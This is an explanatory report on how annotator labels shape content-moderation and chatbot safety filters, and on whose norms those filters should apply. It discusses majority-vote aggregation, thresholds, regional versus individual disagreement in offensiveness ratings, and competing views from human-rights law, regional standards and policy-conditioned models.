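# Safety filters trained on crowd labels, and their fit with local norms

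## How crowd labels become a safety filter

A safety filter is an automatic system that flags, removes or blocks content. Social media platforms run these filters on posts and comments, and chatbot developers run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Most filters depend on labels, which are judgments people have made about individual items, such as that a comment is safe, an image is unsafe, or a reply scores three out of five for harm. The people who make these judgments, usually for pay, are called annotators or raters. Once a model can predict their labels, a company can apply it to millions of items that no annotator has seen, including items from countries where none of the annotators live.

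People disagree about what is harmful, both within and between countries. A norm mismatch occurs when a filter reads a post correctly but its decision departs from local judgment because its training labels reflect a different standard. A language failure occurs when the filter misreads a language, dialect, slang or context. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how a standard gets into a filter.

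The developer samples items, writes guidelines, and recruits annotators. The developer then collects several labels per item, reduces them to one, trains a model to predict that label, and chooses the score at which the filter acts. Norms can enter at every step except training, which mostly passes on what the earlier steps put in.

### Items and guidelines

A model learns little about content missing from its examples, so the choice of items to label matters. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a study in 21 countries, used 4,554 English-language comments from two collections that already had toxicity labels. Half were chosen as likely to divide raters because their average toxicity scores were near the middle of the scale. Another 40% mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10% expressed moral sentiments.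 These choices suit research on disagreement, but the first relies on earlier raters' views of what is debatable. A comment those raters found plainly harmless had little chance of selection, however offensive it might be elsewhere. Caste was not among the listed identities, so an insult about caste would be included mainly by chance.

The guidelines then determine what question the annotators answer. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive labelling, which asks raters for their own view, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply someone else's rule. Disagreement between raters is information about their views under the descriptive approach, but under the prescriptive approach it means that a rater has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and it should be fixed. A platform enforcing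 its own content policy needs prescriptive labels, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the same advice. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets commit to neither approach, so their labels are poor both as a survey of opinion and as an application of any rule.

In a small experiment, sixty annotators, randomly split into three groups of twenty, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal views, and pairs of annotators agreed on 73.9% of posts on average. The second group applied detailed guidelines and agreed on 93.7%. The third group received only a short definition of hate speech and agreed on 72.5%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. Annotators given the short definition appeared to have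 a rule to follow, but they still applied their own views.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern across countries in an earlier version of the 21-country study. They gave half of their participants a definition of extremely offensive language and the other half none. Regional differences were smaller with the definition but still significant. The F statistic, which compares variation between regions with variation within them, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it.

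Long guidelines produce more agreement among raters, but agreement only shows that the labels are consistent. Long guidelines also shift the choice of norms from the raters to whoever writes the rules. If the company publishes the rules, outsiders can read them and object. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Even guidelines that long have gaps, which raters fill with their own judgment. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually keep no record of which guideline they relied on for each item. This makes it hard to check afterwards where they used their own judgment.

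Guidelines also limit which harms a rater can report. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 annotators to rate AI-generated images and say whether they were biased, sexually explicit or violent. The annotators also left 5,372 optional comments, many about things the form had no category for. Fear was the emotion they mentioned most, sometimes about images they had rated as harmless. However, a third of the annotators wrote no comments and 14% wrote more than twenty each, so the comments overrepresent a talkative minority.

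A less obvious choice is whether to ask about the rule at all. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented rules for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. Some participants saw the rule and said whether an item broke it. Others never saw the rule and only reported whether the features it prohibits were present, and the researchers worked out the violations from those answers. (They call these feature reports "descriptive", which is not what Röttger and colleagues mean by the word.) The second method produced more violations in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. Models trained on the feature reports also found violations where people judging by the rule saw none. The effect was weakest for online comments, the setting most relevant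 to this report. Without added context, only 3.5% of the comments received significantly different labels under the two methods. The researchers suspect that using feature reports is standard practice in systems that enforce rules, and they name Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, as an example.

### From five votes to one label

Several annotators usually judge each item, and the developer reduces their answers to a single label. The most common method is the majority vote, which keeps the label that most annotators chose and discards the rest. Röttger and colleagues warn that this risks discarding minority beliefs. The extent of the loss depends on who the annotators are.

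Suppose that one in five raters in region A finds a certain post unsafe, and seven in ten raters in region B do. Five raters vote. If each of them has the same independent chance *p* of choosing "unsafe", the post receives the unsafe label when three, four or five of them do:

P(unsafe label) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

With all five raters from region A, *p* is 0.2 and the sum is 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003, or about 6%. With all five from region B, *p* is 0.7 and the sum is 0.3087 + 0.3602 + 0.1681, or about 84%. If the developer instead draws raters at random from a pool that is 80% A and 20% B, the chance that any one rater says "unsafe" is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.3, and the sum is 0.1323 + 0.0284 + 0.0024, or about 16%. The post is therefore labeled safe about five times in six, even though region B makes up a fifth of the pool.

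Hiring more raters from the same pool makes this worse. With twenty-five votes instead of five, the mixed pool labels the post unsafe only about 2% of the time, because a larger sample reproduces the pool's majority more faithfully. A different aggregation rule changes the picture a good deal more:

| Pool | Chance that one rater says "unsafe" | Unsafe if 3 of 5 say so | Unsafe if 2 of 5 say so | Unsafe if any 1 of 5 says so |
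|---|---|---|---|---|
| All region A | 0.20 | 6% | 26% | 67% |
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.30 | 16% | 47% | 83% |
| All region B | 0.70 | 84% | 97% | 99.8% |

The one-vote rule protects region B's view, but it also labels the post unsafe two times in three when every rater comes from region A, where four in five raters see nothing wrong with it.

The same thing happens with real votes. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) sorted raters into four groups of countries, according to whether national surveys show more traditional or more secular values, and more concern with survival or with self-expression. One item was an angry comment telling the Roman Catholic Church to wise up. None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression group found it harmful, but all five from the traditional, self-expression group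 did. A majority vote across these thirteen raters would label the comment safe. Another item praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality. Eleven of fifteen raters from the secular, self-expression group called it harmful, as did one of five from the secular, survival group. A majority vote would label this comment unsafe, by twelve votes out of twenty, but only because the first group supplied three quarters of the raters. If the two groups had equal weight, the share calling it harmful would fall to 47%.

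Both comments are what Saakyan and colleagues call culturally sensitive items, meaning that raters from exactly one group would probably judge them unsafe while the other groups would judge them safe. In most of the datasets they examined, roughly 10% of items were culturally sensitive, or about 3% overall under a stricter test of "probably". They call the 10% a false negative rate, but it is a share of all the items they could compare, whereas statisticians normally use that term for a share of the unsafe items.

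### The score and the threshold

Training adjusts a model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. For most filters, the output is a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of an "unsafe" label. If the training data held many posts like the one in the worked example, a well-trained model would score a new one at about 0.06, 0.16 or 0.84, depending on the annotator pool. The score therefore predicts what a particular group of annotators would have decided, though people can easily mistake it for a measure of harm.

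Someone must then choose the threshold above which the filter acts. At 0.5, the filter removes the post only if the raters all came from region B. At 0.1, it also removes the post when the raters came from the mixed pool, although most people in that pool saw no harm in it.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A false positive flags content that the applicable standard allows, and blocking or deleting such content is over-removal. A false negative lets through content that the standard forbids. If a false positive does damage *a* and a false negative does damage *b*, the threshold that minimizes expected damage is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A company that considers a missed threat four times as bad as a wrongly deleted post should set the threshold at 0.2, and one that considers the wrongful deletion four times as bad should set it at 0.8. Labels cannot determine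 *a* and *b*, however many are collected. Whether a decision is an error also depends on the standard applied. Leaving the example post online is a false negative by the standard of region B's majority but a correct decision by that of region A's.

When raters use a scale, a cut-off turns each rating into "safe" or "unsafe" before the vote. Saakyan and colleagues counted any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe, to miss as little unsafe content as possible. In one of their datasets, this made every item unsafe, so they raised the cut-off there to 3.

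### Three routes into a chatbot

Labels can shape a chatbot before, during and after the training that teaches it how to reply.

The earliest route is filtering the training text. A chatbot's underlying model learns from an enormous collection of documents, and developers can score these with a classifier built on human labels and drop any that score above a threshold. Errors at this stage are hard to see because nobody is notified when the filter drops certain pages in a certain dialect, whereas a user whose post disappears from a platform can complain.

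Training on human preferences comes later, usually as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which assigns each reply a number *r* such that the predicted chance of raters preferring reply X to reply Y is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(X) − *r*(Y))). Further training then makes high-reward replies more likely. Suppose that 30% of raters want the chatbot to refuse a certain request and 70% want it to answer. The fitted reward for refusing is 0.85 below the reward for answering, so training pushes the chatbot towards answering for every user, much as if the item had been decided by majority vote.

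Finally, a guard model is a separate language model that judges whether a user's message or the chatbot's reply is safe, and the developer can block whatever it marks as unsafe. It occupies a similar place in the chain to a platform's filter. It is the easiest of the three to adapt because a company can replace the guard model in one country without changing the chatbot, or use a policy-conditioned filter, which reads a written rule along with the content.

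Platform moderation and chatbot safety overlap in practice. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues note that developers now use techniques from comment moderation to test and restrain chatbots, and that Meta evaluated its Llama 2 model with ToxiGen, a dataset for toxicity detection. Someone's judgment about a social media comment can therefore end up limiting what a chatbot says.

### Who does the labelling

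Some developers and research groups label in-house, which is slow and expensive. A team of twelve academics that labelled 72 annotation tasks described in 41 papers put the cost at about €6,300 in staff time. Commercial developers mostly outsource the work. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva (2026) counted at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some are outsourcing firms, such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, which typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service. Others are crowdwork platforms, such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI, where large pools of remote workers take on single tasks or projects. The count is based on public information and is probably too low.

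Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but much of the labour is in the Global South, where wages are lower. The American workforce is also sizeable. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of the data annotation industry*, which the vendor Scale AI has promoted, puts it at nearly 200,000 "flexible earning opportunities" in 2024. Of the roughly 900 American annotators in its survey, 84% held at least a bachelor's degree. They are not typical of Americans, and there is no reason to assume that annotators in Nairobi or Manila are typical of their countries either.

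Working conditions affect what a label means. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes Brazilians who fact-checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen. They had to check 40 an hour, at about ten US cents each, and some got the answers from ChatGPT. The same pressures could apply to judging harm, although it is a slightly different task, and a developer can't learn anything about Brazilian norms from a label that a worker copies from a chatbot.

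Few outsiders can find out who labelled what. Dias reports that job listings often hide the client behind a project nickname and that workers must often sign non-disclosure agreements. According to Silva, Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to name the annotation services behind their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, one of which covers where data workers live, what they earn and what protections they have. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the index changed its questions and added companies in between. The pool of raters can also change for reasons unrelated to norms. When Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, it said the work would go to new suppliers, so the raters presumably changed too.

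Academic work is more open, though often not about who the annotators are. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers frequently reported how annotators were recruited and how much they labelled, but often left out their social background, language proficiency and training. Reporting improved unevenly over the period. The gap is wide in safety research, where Saakyan and colleagues went through 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that reported both the demographics and the geography of their raters.

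Records of raters' backgrounds are often missing or incomplete, partly out of habit. Researchers have long treated annotators as interchangeable, and a majority vote that reduces five answers to one leaves no individual judgments for a rater's background to explain. Outsourcing also contributes. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark designed to cover many cultures, recruited annotators mainly through two outside providers and ended up with different demographic data for different regions; for one group, the vendor had not asked about religion. There are also good reasons to collect less, since detailed records make raters easier to identify, and in many countries a question about non-binary gender could put them at risk. Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth to nationality, because raters with several nationalities may report whichever one earns the best rate on a crowdwork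 platform. Raters' values are harder to collect than their locations. To measure them, Davani and colleagues had each rater respond to 36 statements about morality after labelling 40 comments.

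## Four views on whose norms a filter should apply

Better records of annotators' backgrounds would show whose norms a filter has learned, but not whose norms it should apply. Facebook put that question to its users in *Hard Questions* (Allan, 2017), which asked who should decide what counts as hate speech in a global online community. Some people favour a single worldwide standard grounded in human rights. Others want standards and raters from the region where the filter operates. A number of researchers think countries are the wrong unit, because people within them disagree so much. Meta's recent statements suggest a fourth possibility, that capable models following written rules will make annotators' origins matter much less.

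### One worldwide standard

The most developed argument for a common standard is in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is a group of 20 experts who make binding decisions on individual posts on Meta's platforms. Its argument starts from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. The treaty binds states, so for companies the Board relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding law but give every company a responsibility to respect human rights. Under Principle 23, companies should "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights" when they face conflicting demands. Local law is therefore not decisive, and neither is local opinion, because the Board regards these standards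 as "applicable worldwide". In 2018, a UN Special Rapporteur asked platforms to treat human rights law as "the authoritative global standard" for free expression, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Special Collection of the Case Law on Freedom of Expression* (2022).

Article 19 allows a restriction on speech only if people can know the rule in advance, the rule serves one of a short list of legitimate aims, and the restriction is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Political criticism receives especially strong protection, although the Board has told Meta to remove posts that incite violence. Local norms might enter through one of the legitimate aims, the protection of public morals. But General Comment No. 34, the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the article, says that such restrictions must not rest on the principles of a single tradition, so a regional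 majority's disgust is not enough to justify one.

The human rights view matters most where the majority is hostile to a minority. Suppose eight in ten raters in a country object to a post defending a religious minority. A majority vote of five local raters would label the post unsafe 94% of the time, and a filter trained on such votes would learn to remove similar posts. On the human rights view, the size of the majority does not affect whether the post may stay.

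The other worry is government influence. In interviews for *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a Center for Democracy & Technology study, platform staff told Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) that uniform policies leave outside actors no room to edit them. The researchers left open whether this works. The Oversight Board fears that restrictions can also spread through chatbots, since the models it tested refused to write criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as criticism of permissive ones. In *An Export We Don't Want*, the Board links restrictive laws in one country to effects on people's rights "no matter where they live".

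Meta's defence of a single rulebook is more practical. In *The Community Standards apply the same to everyone, everywhere*, Meta says this is because its services are global communities. Bickert (2020), then Facebook's vice president for content policy, argued in *Online Content Regulation* that country-specific rules would interfere with communication across borders. If users in Dhaka and Dublin argued under different rulebooks, half of their conversation might disappear. Elswah and colleagues heard similar reasoning from staff at other companies, who wanted two people posting about the same news event to be treated the same. Moderators added that a single policy was easier to learn.

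Facebook handled local law separately from its global rules. Harvard Law School's *The View from Inside Facebook* recounts a 2018 event at which Bickert gave the example of flag burning, which is illegal in India. After considering the legal issues, the company would block a flag-burning post there and leave it online elsewhere.

A single rulebook can also be more predictable than a set of local ones, but only if people can understand it. In one hate speech case, about 40 human reviewers wrongly concluded that the content broke no rule. The Oversight Board blamed unclear wording and guidance, which did not meet the requirement that people know in advance how a rule may limit their speech.

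Applying one rule everywhere does not make it compatible with human rights either. Meta prohibited images of bare-chested indigenous women, with occasional exceptions that it did not make public, and one of its automated classifiers removed a tourist's photograph of two Himba women in Namibia. In *Ban on Showing Indigenous Nudity Disproportionately Limits Expression*, the Oversight Board reversed that removal and another involving Himba people, because nudity is an accepted part of Himba custom. A majority also ruled that Meta should have removed a newspaper's image of a woman, apparently from the Karo people of Ethiopia, that illustrated an article about Mayan parenting. A minority thought the mix-up too small to matter. The Board asked for a public exception for nudity that reflects "socially accepted custom and belief". Its worldwide rule would thus have different results for different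 peoples, and reviewers would need local knowledge to apply it. Meta's response, *Images of partially nude indigenous woman*, committed only to exploring an update and noted that its internal guidelines already account for "local regional context" when staff escalate a case.

Lawyers have also questioned how much guidance human rights law can give. *Applying International Human Rights Law for Use by Facebook* objects that the decisions of human rights tribunals are "often flawed and inconsistent". A more basic difficulty for anyone building a filter is that Article 19 is only a few sentences long, far too short to settle individual posts, so somebody must write detailed guidelines and train raters to apply them. Human rights law rules out some answers, but whoever writes the guidelines must still decide how to treat many borderline insults.

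### Standards and raters from the region

Critics of the single rulebook argue that it is not neutral. Elswah and colleagues spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, and concluded that many supposedly global policies "originate from U.S. laws and norms". If they are right, a uniform standard applies one region's norms to everyone.

The case for regional standards rests partly on harms that outsiders fail to notice. Tamil speakers told the researchers that platforms removed other kinds of harassment but ignored similar harassment based on caste, because American policies did not list caste as a protected characteristic. This is not true of every platform, since Meta's hate speech policy has listed caste for several years. Even when a policy forbids caste insults, moderators may miss one if none of them recognises the word.

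In the Maghreb, moderators had to approve images that the American rules permitted but local people considered immodest. These moderators understood the content but disagreed with the standard, which is a norm mismatch. The problems in Quechua were more mixed. Companies had translated a policy from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, and some of the concepts meant to capture offensive speech had no relevance in Quechua. Former moderators also described harmful Quechua posts that stayed online because the insults had no Spanish equivalent and so matched no written violation.

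Supporters of regional standards also argue that, for a rule to be legitimate, the people who live with it should help to set it. Shahid and Vashistha (2023), in *Decolonizing Content Moderation*, interviewed 19 Bangladeshi users whom Facebook had restricted for breaking its rules. These users felt that Facebook judged them by Western social norms, rarely explained its decisions and gave them few ways to appeal. Shahid and Vashistha describe users in the Global South as controlled by a "Western hegemony which decides what forms of expressions are acceptable locally". They see this as a continuation of colonial relations, in which companies profit from a market while controlling what counts as proper conduct there. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, extended the criticism to automated moderation through interviews with 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful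 content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua.

The 2023 interviews show how some users experience moderation, but not how often Facebook's standard conflicts with Bangladeshi opinion. Everyone interviewed had had a moderation decision go against them, and nobody asked a wider group of Bangladeshis about the disputed posts. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani campaign group, nonetheless cites the study in *One Size Fits All* (2026) to support its argument that uniform moderation ignores local norms and lets abuse through.

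Another argument against the global approach comes from how companies run it. A policy lead at an American platform told Elswah and colleagues that the team followed a "coverage model" and considered tailoring enforcement to a particular language only in a crisis or under government pressure. If that is typical, companies with a uniform policy do respond to local demands, but governments are more likely to be heard than ordinary users.

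Regional raters are available, too. The same researchers met language technology experts who had built datasets for their own dialects, often with students and friends as annotators, and who felt that the large companies ignored them. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to content according to each country's language, norms and context. Users liked this, but a company with billions of users could not easily copy it, because the forum has only three million and relies mainly on human moderators.

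Few supporters of regional standards want whoever holds power locally to set the rules. Elswah and colleagues warn that local rules like TikTok's can suppress speech on women's rights, LGBTQ+ issues and politics. Shahid and Vashistha note that when platforms hire local moderators, they often draw them from government agencies and existing hierarchies, which can then pursue dissidents in the name of fighting rumours. The people affected by a rule are often not those with authority in the region, and a company recruiting "local raters" may not know which group it has hired.

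### Disagreement within countries

Bickert herself gave a good argument against setting norms by country. She told reporters in 2018 that words such as "bullying" and "threat" mean different things in different parts of the world, but that "people sitting in the same room will often define these things differently" as well. Fortune's *Facebook Tries to Bring More Transparency to Opaque Set of Guidelines* (2018) quotes the remark as her reason for publishing very detailed definitions. Some researchers agree that people in the same room disagree, but argue that a filter should therefore represent the disagreement instead of trying to settle it with a definition.

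Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues treat deciding whether a comment is offensive as a moral judgment about where acceptable language ends. A rater who disagrees with the majority may therefore have read the text correctly and care about different things, rather than have made a mistake. The study's participants responded to 36 statements measuring six such concerns, including care for others, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and purity. People in the same country differ on all of these. In the study's data, individual differences accounted for far more of the variation in ratings than country or region did.

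They recommend an approach to alignment "beyond socio-demographic categorizations", which would take account of people's values as well as their nationality, age or gender. They also report substantial differences between regions and suggest that developers may need culturally informed data, so their work supports regional standards as well. But it undermines the idea that a few raters from a country can represent everyone who lives there.

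One reply is that countries are too large, and that a developer should ask the community a post concerns. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* with slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed and use among themselves to express solidarity or pride. Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators judged posts containing a slur aimed at their own group, with 100 posts per slur. They noted features such as whom the slur targeted and whether it was derogatory, and decided whether they would report the post as hate speech.

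Members of the same group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on a scale like that of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.21 among the women, 0.15 among the LGBTQIA+ annotators and 0.06 among the Black annotators. Specifying whether a post's author belonged to the group hardly helped, as agreement on reporting the post was 0.18 if the author did and 0.15 if not. Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators and traced some of the differences to personal history. They conclude that "there is no singular belief system or shared opinion that a community holds".

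Only 21 people completed the task, and the researchers make no claim that they are representative. The researchers recruited through organisations for people working in AI, partly to keep education and technical knowledge similar, which makes the disagreement more striking. But they gave the annotators no training, and personal judgments about hate speech tend to differ whoever makes them. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, annotators who gave their own views and were not chosen for any shared identity reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.20. The two studies' figures are not strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that belonging to the targeted group produces a common standard. Some of the disagreement may also come from missing context, because the annotators saw isolated posts without the tone and relationships that help a reader understand how a slur is meant.

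A filter built on this view would keep the individual labels. It might report that 30% of raters object to a post, identify which groups they belong to, or predict how a particular user would react. This is easiest when people can receive different results, such as when users choose how much crude language to see in their own feeds. It is harder when a platform must decide whether to delete a post for everyone, because any threshold, whether 30% or 50%, turns the disagreement back into a single answer. Supporters of human rights standards also object that an accurate record of opinion includes the opinions of people who want a minority silenced, and that it does not show how much weight those opinions deserve.

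### Written rules and capable models

One argument for written rules is that they can be easier to change than labels. A conventional filter's norm exists only in thousands of labels, so changing it means collecting new labels and retraining the filter. To cover caste, a company using such a filter must find posts with caste insults and raters who recognise them. With a policy-conditioned filter, which takes a written rule as input, the company can add a sentence to the rule, provided the model has already learned the insults in its general training.

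If that works, the raters' origins should matter much less, because their moral views would no longer set the standard. They would only help the model understand language. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, which gives some reason to think that explicit rules reduce the influence of personal values. A model also doesn't get tired or forget which country's rules apply. Elswah and colleagues repeatedly heard from moderators working with regional policies who forgot which rules applied.

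Meta (2026) comes close to this position without stating it in these terms. In March it announced that it would gradually move content enforcement to more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside vendors. It says the systems can "adapt to understand cultural nuance", including regional code words, emoji meanings and slang, in languages spoken by 98% of people online. It also says AI helps it apply human judgment "more consistently", and that the Community Standards are not changing.

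Meta promises to use local understanding to apply a global rule. That would reduce language failures, but it would do nothing for the Maghrebi moderators who understood the images and objected to the standard, unless Meta also rewrote the standard for their region. Written rules make such a rewrite easy, so the technology suits worldwide and regional standards equally well.

In *Bending the Rules* (2026), legal scholars Keydar, Mor and colleagues doubt that a model applying a written rule is really bound by it. They use the legal distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule because the legislator decides in advance what is allowed, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because a police officer or judge decides afterwards. Supporters of rules value them for equal treatment and predictability, while supporters of standards reply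 that rigid rules can produce unjust results in unusual cases. Facebook's hate speech policy became more rule-like over the years, at least until 2025, but Keydar and colleagues argue that enforcement by language models has moved in the other direction. A model adjusts to the context of each post through a vast number of small distinctions that nobody wrote down, which they call "rules by the millions".

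If a policy forbids "degrading" remarks about a religion, the model applying it still determines which remarks count as degrading. It learned what the word covers from its training text and from people who rated its earlier answers. If those people came mostly from one part of the world, their norms could still affect how the model applies the policy. A longer policy with many examples would leave less to interpretation, much as longer guidelines do for human raters, but someone has to choose the examples. The model's explanations of its decisions are not a reliable check, since the Oversight Board cautions that the reasons language models give are not dependable accounts of why they acted.

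The Oversight Board has welcomed some of Meta's plan, especially the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages. But its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues (2026), worry in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* about language models deciding what people may say "without human rights considerations necessarily at their core". They asked Meta to publish results on how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. The Board has since had early, confidential access to the new system. In October, it published *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), which invited evidence on how such systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, and on how outsiders could audit them.

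### The facts in dispute

Recall the post that one in five raters in region A and seven in ten in region B found unsafe. The four views lead to different decisions about it:

| View | Region A | Region B | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worldwide standard | Same decision as in B | Same decision as in A | Whether removal is necessary and proportionate |
| Regional standards | Stays online | Comes down | The judgment of people in each region |
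| Represented disagreement | Filter reports 20% objecting | Filter reports 70% objecting | A user's settings or a chosen threshold |
| Written rules | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | The wording, and how the model interprets it |

Part of this dispute is about values, and data can't resolve that part. Someone who thinks a majority has no right to silence a minority will not change their mind on learning that the majority is 90%. But each view also relies on factual claims that researchers can test.

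The choice among these views depends partly on how much regions differ. If the differences are small, a worldwide standard does little harm, and using separate pools of raters adds little. If people within each region differ much more than the regions do, there is a stronger case for representing individual disagreement. But even a small average difference between regions can change many decisions. If 45% of people in one region and 55% in another object to a post, two people from different regions are barely more likely to disagree than two people from the same region. A filter that follows each region's majority would still give the post opposite labels in the two regions.

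It also matters whose judgments today's filters reproduce. The charge that platforms export American norms would be much stronger if their filters agreed with American raters more than with others, and weaker if they agreed with no group in particular. The location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to whose judgments its filters reproduce, because workers in the Global South do much of the labelling. A filter could combine a policy written in California with the judgments of annotators in Nairobi and not agree closely with people in either place.

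When a filter fails, researchers need to know whether it misinterpreted the post or applied a standard that local people reject. Better language models can fix misinterpretations without any change in the rules, which would favour Meta's plan. If the standard is the problem, a better model would only enforce it more reliably.

Experiments can also show which adaptations work. A developer could train one filter on local labels and another on a mixed pool, then ask local people who took no part in the labelling which filter makes better decisions on new posts. To test the claim for written rules, a developer could keep the rule and the model's design fixed, change where the training labels come from, and count how many decisions change. If almost none do, the origin of the labels has lost most of its importance.

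The remaining question is who would control an adapted filter. Regional standards could give more say to the people affected, or to a ministry that wants criticism of it removed. A worldwide standard leaves the company in charge, subject to whatever outside supervision it accepts. If a filter is designed to represent disagreement, someone still has to choose which groups to count and how much weight to give each. Whoever can edit the policy controls a policy-conditioned filter. Companies publish some figures on government requests to remove content, but Elswah and colleagues point out that governments' influence on the policies themselves is often hidden, particularly in countries that restrict civil society and have a weak rule of law.

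## How much judgments of harm differ between regions and between individuals

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues surveyed people in 21 countries and found that people in different regions judge the same text differently on average, but people within a region differ from one another far more. Research on hate speech, chatbots and AI-generated images has produced broadly similar results, and also suggests that groups of countries reach opposite verdicts on a noticeable minority of items.

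### The 21-country survey

The researchers recruited 4,309 people through an online survey panel and sorted their countries into eight regions, including Latin America, Western Europe and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Each participant rated 35 of the 4,554 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each comment.

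If the bottom of the scale counts as 0, ratings averaged 1.19 among participants in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The exceptions were North America with Western Europe, Oceania with the Sinosphere, and sub-Saharan Africa with the "Indian cultural sphere" (India and Singapore). The regional differences persisted when the researchers accounted for age, gender and socio-economic status, one at a time.

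With about 150,000 ratings, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The largest gap between regional averages was 0.39 points, while the standard deviations of ratings within the four regions just mentioned were about 1.2 to 1.5 points. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions.

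Saakyan and colleagues later analysed the same ratings with a different model and found a smaller role for individuals. They estimated that differences between raters accounted for about 22% of the variance, and differences between comments for another 22%. The model could not explain the other 56%, which includes random error and the reactions of particular people to particular comments. Adding groups of culturally similar countries to the model explained only about 1% of the variance. The shares depend on the model, but geography explains by far the least in both analyses.

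The 176 Chinese participants gave an unusually low average rating, below 0.6, while the averages in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina were all above 1.2. Two thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50 years old, compared with half or fewer in every other country, so the low ratings may reflect whom the panel recruited rather than Chinese norms. The regional differences remained when Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues excluded China, but the Sinosphere would probably no longer have had the lowest average. China supplied a third of the region's participants, so the other three countries together must have averaged about 0.9 or more, which is above Oceania's average. Participants in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give lower ratings, but this relationship was significant only without the Chinese data (p = 0.005, compared with 0.18 with it).

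Half of the participants received a definition, which reduced regional differences only slightly. It covered only what counts as "extremely" offensive, such as profanity or fighting words meant to insult someone, so participants still had to decide for themselves what was mildly offensive. The small effect is therefore poor evidence against detailed guidelines like those that produced so much agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

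### Moral values

To find out why regions differ, the researchers compared the ratings with participants' answers to the moral questionnaire. Two of its six concerns, Care (avoiding physical and emotional harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), accounted for part of the regional differences. Regions differed in their scores on both, and people with higher scores tended to find the comments more offensive.

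The evidence is clearest for differences within countries. A participant who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For Purity, the difference was 0.05 points. Differences between national averages had no significant effect for either concern, but they may still matter. The estimated effect of a country's average Care score was 0.27, about twice the individual effect, though with only 21 countries the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

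These effects are small compared with the spread of the ratings, so Care and Purity leave most of the disagreement between individuals unexplained. Some of the link might also come from people's habits in answering questionnaires. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same survey, grouped participants with similar moral profiles into six clusters. People in one cluster agreed strongly with statements about all six concerns, and most of them came from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. They may care strongly about all six, or they may tend to choose high numbers on any scale, including the one for offensiveness.

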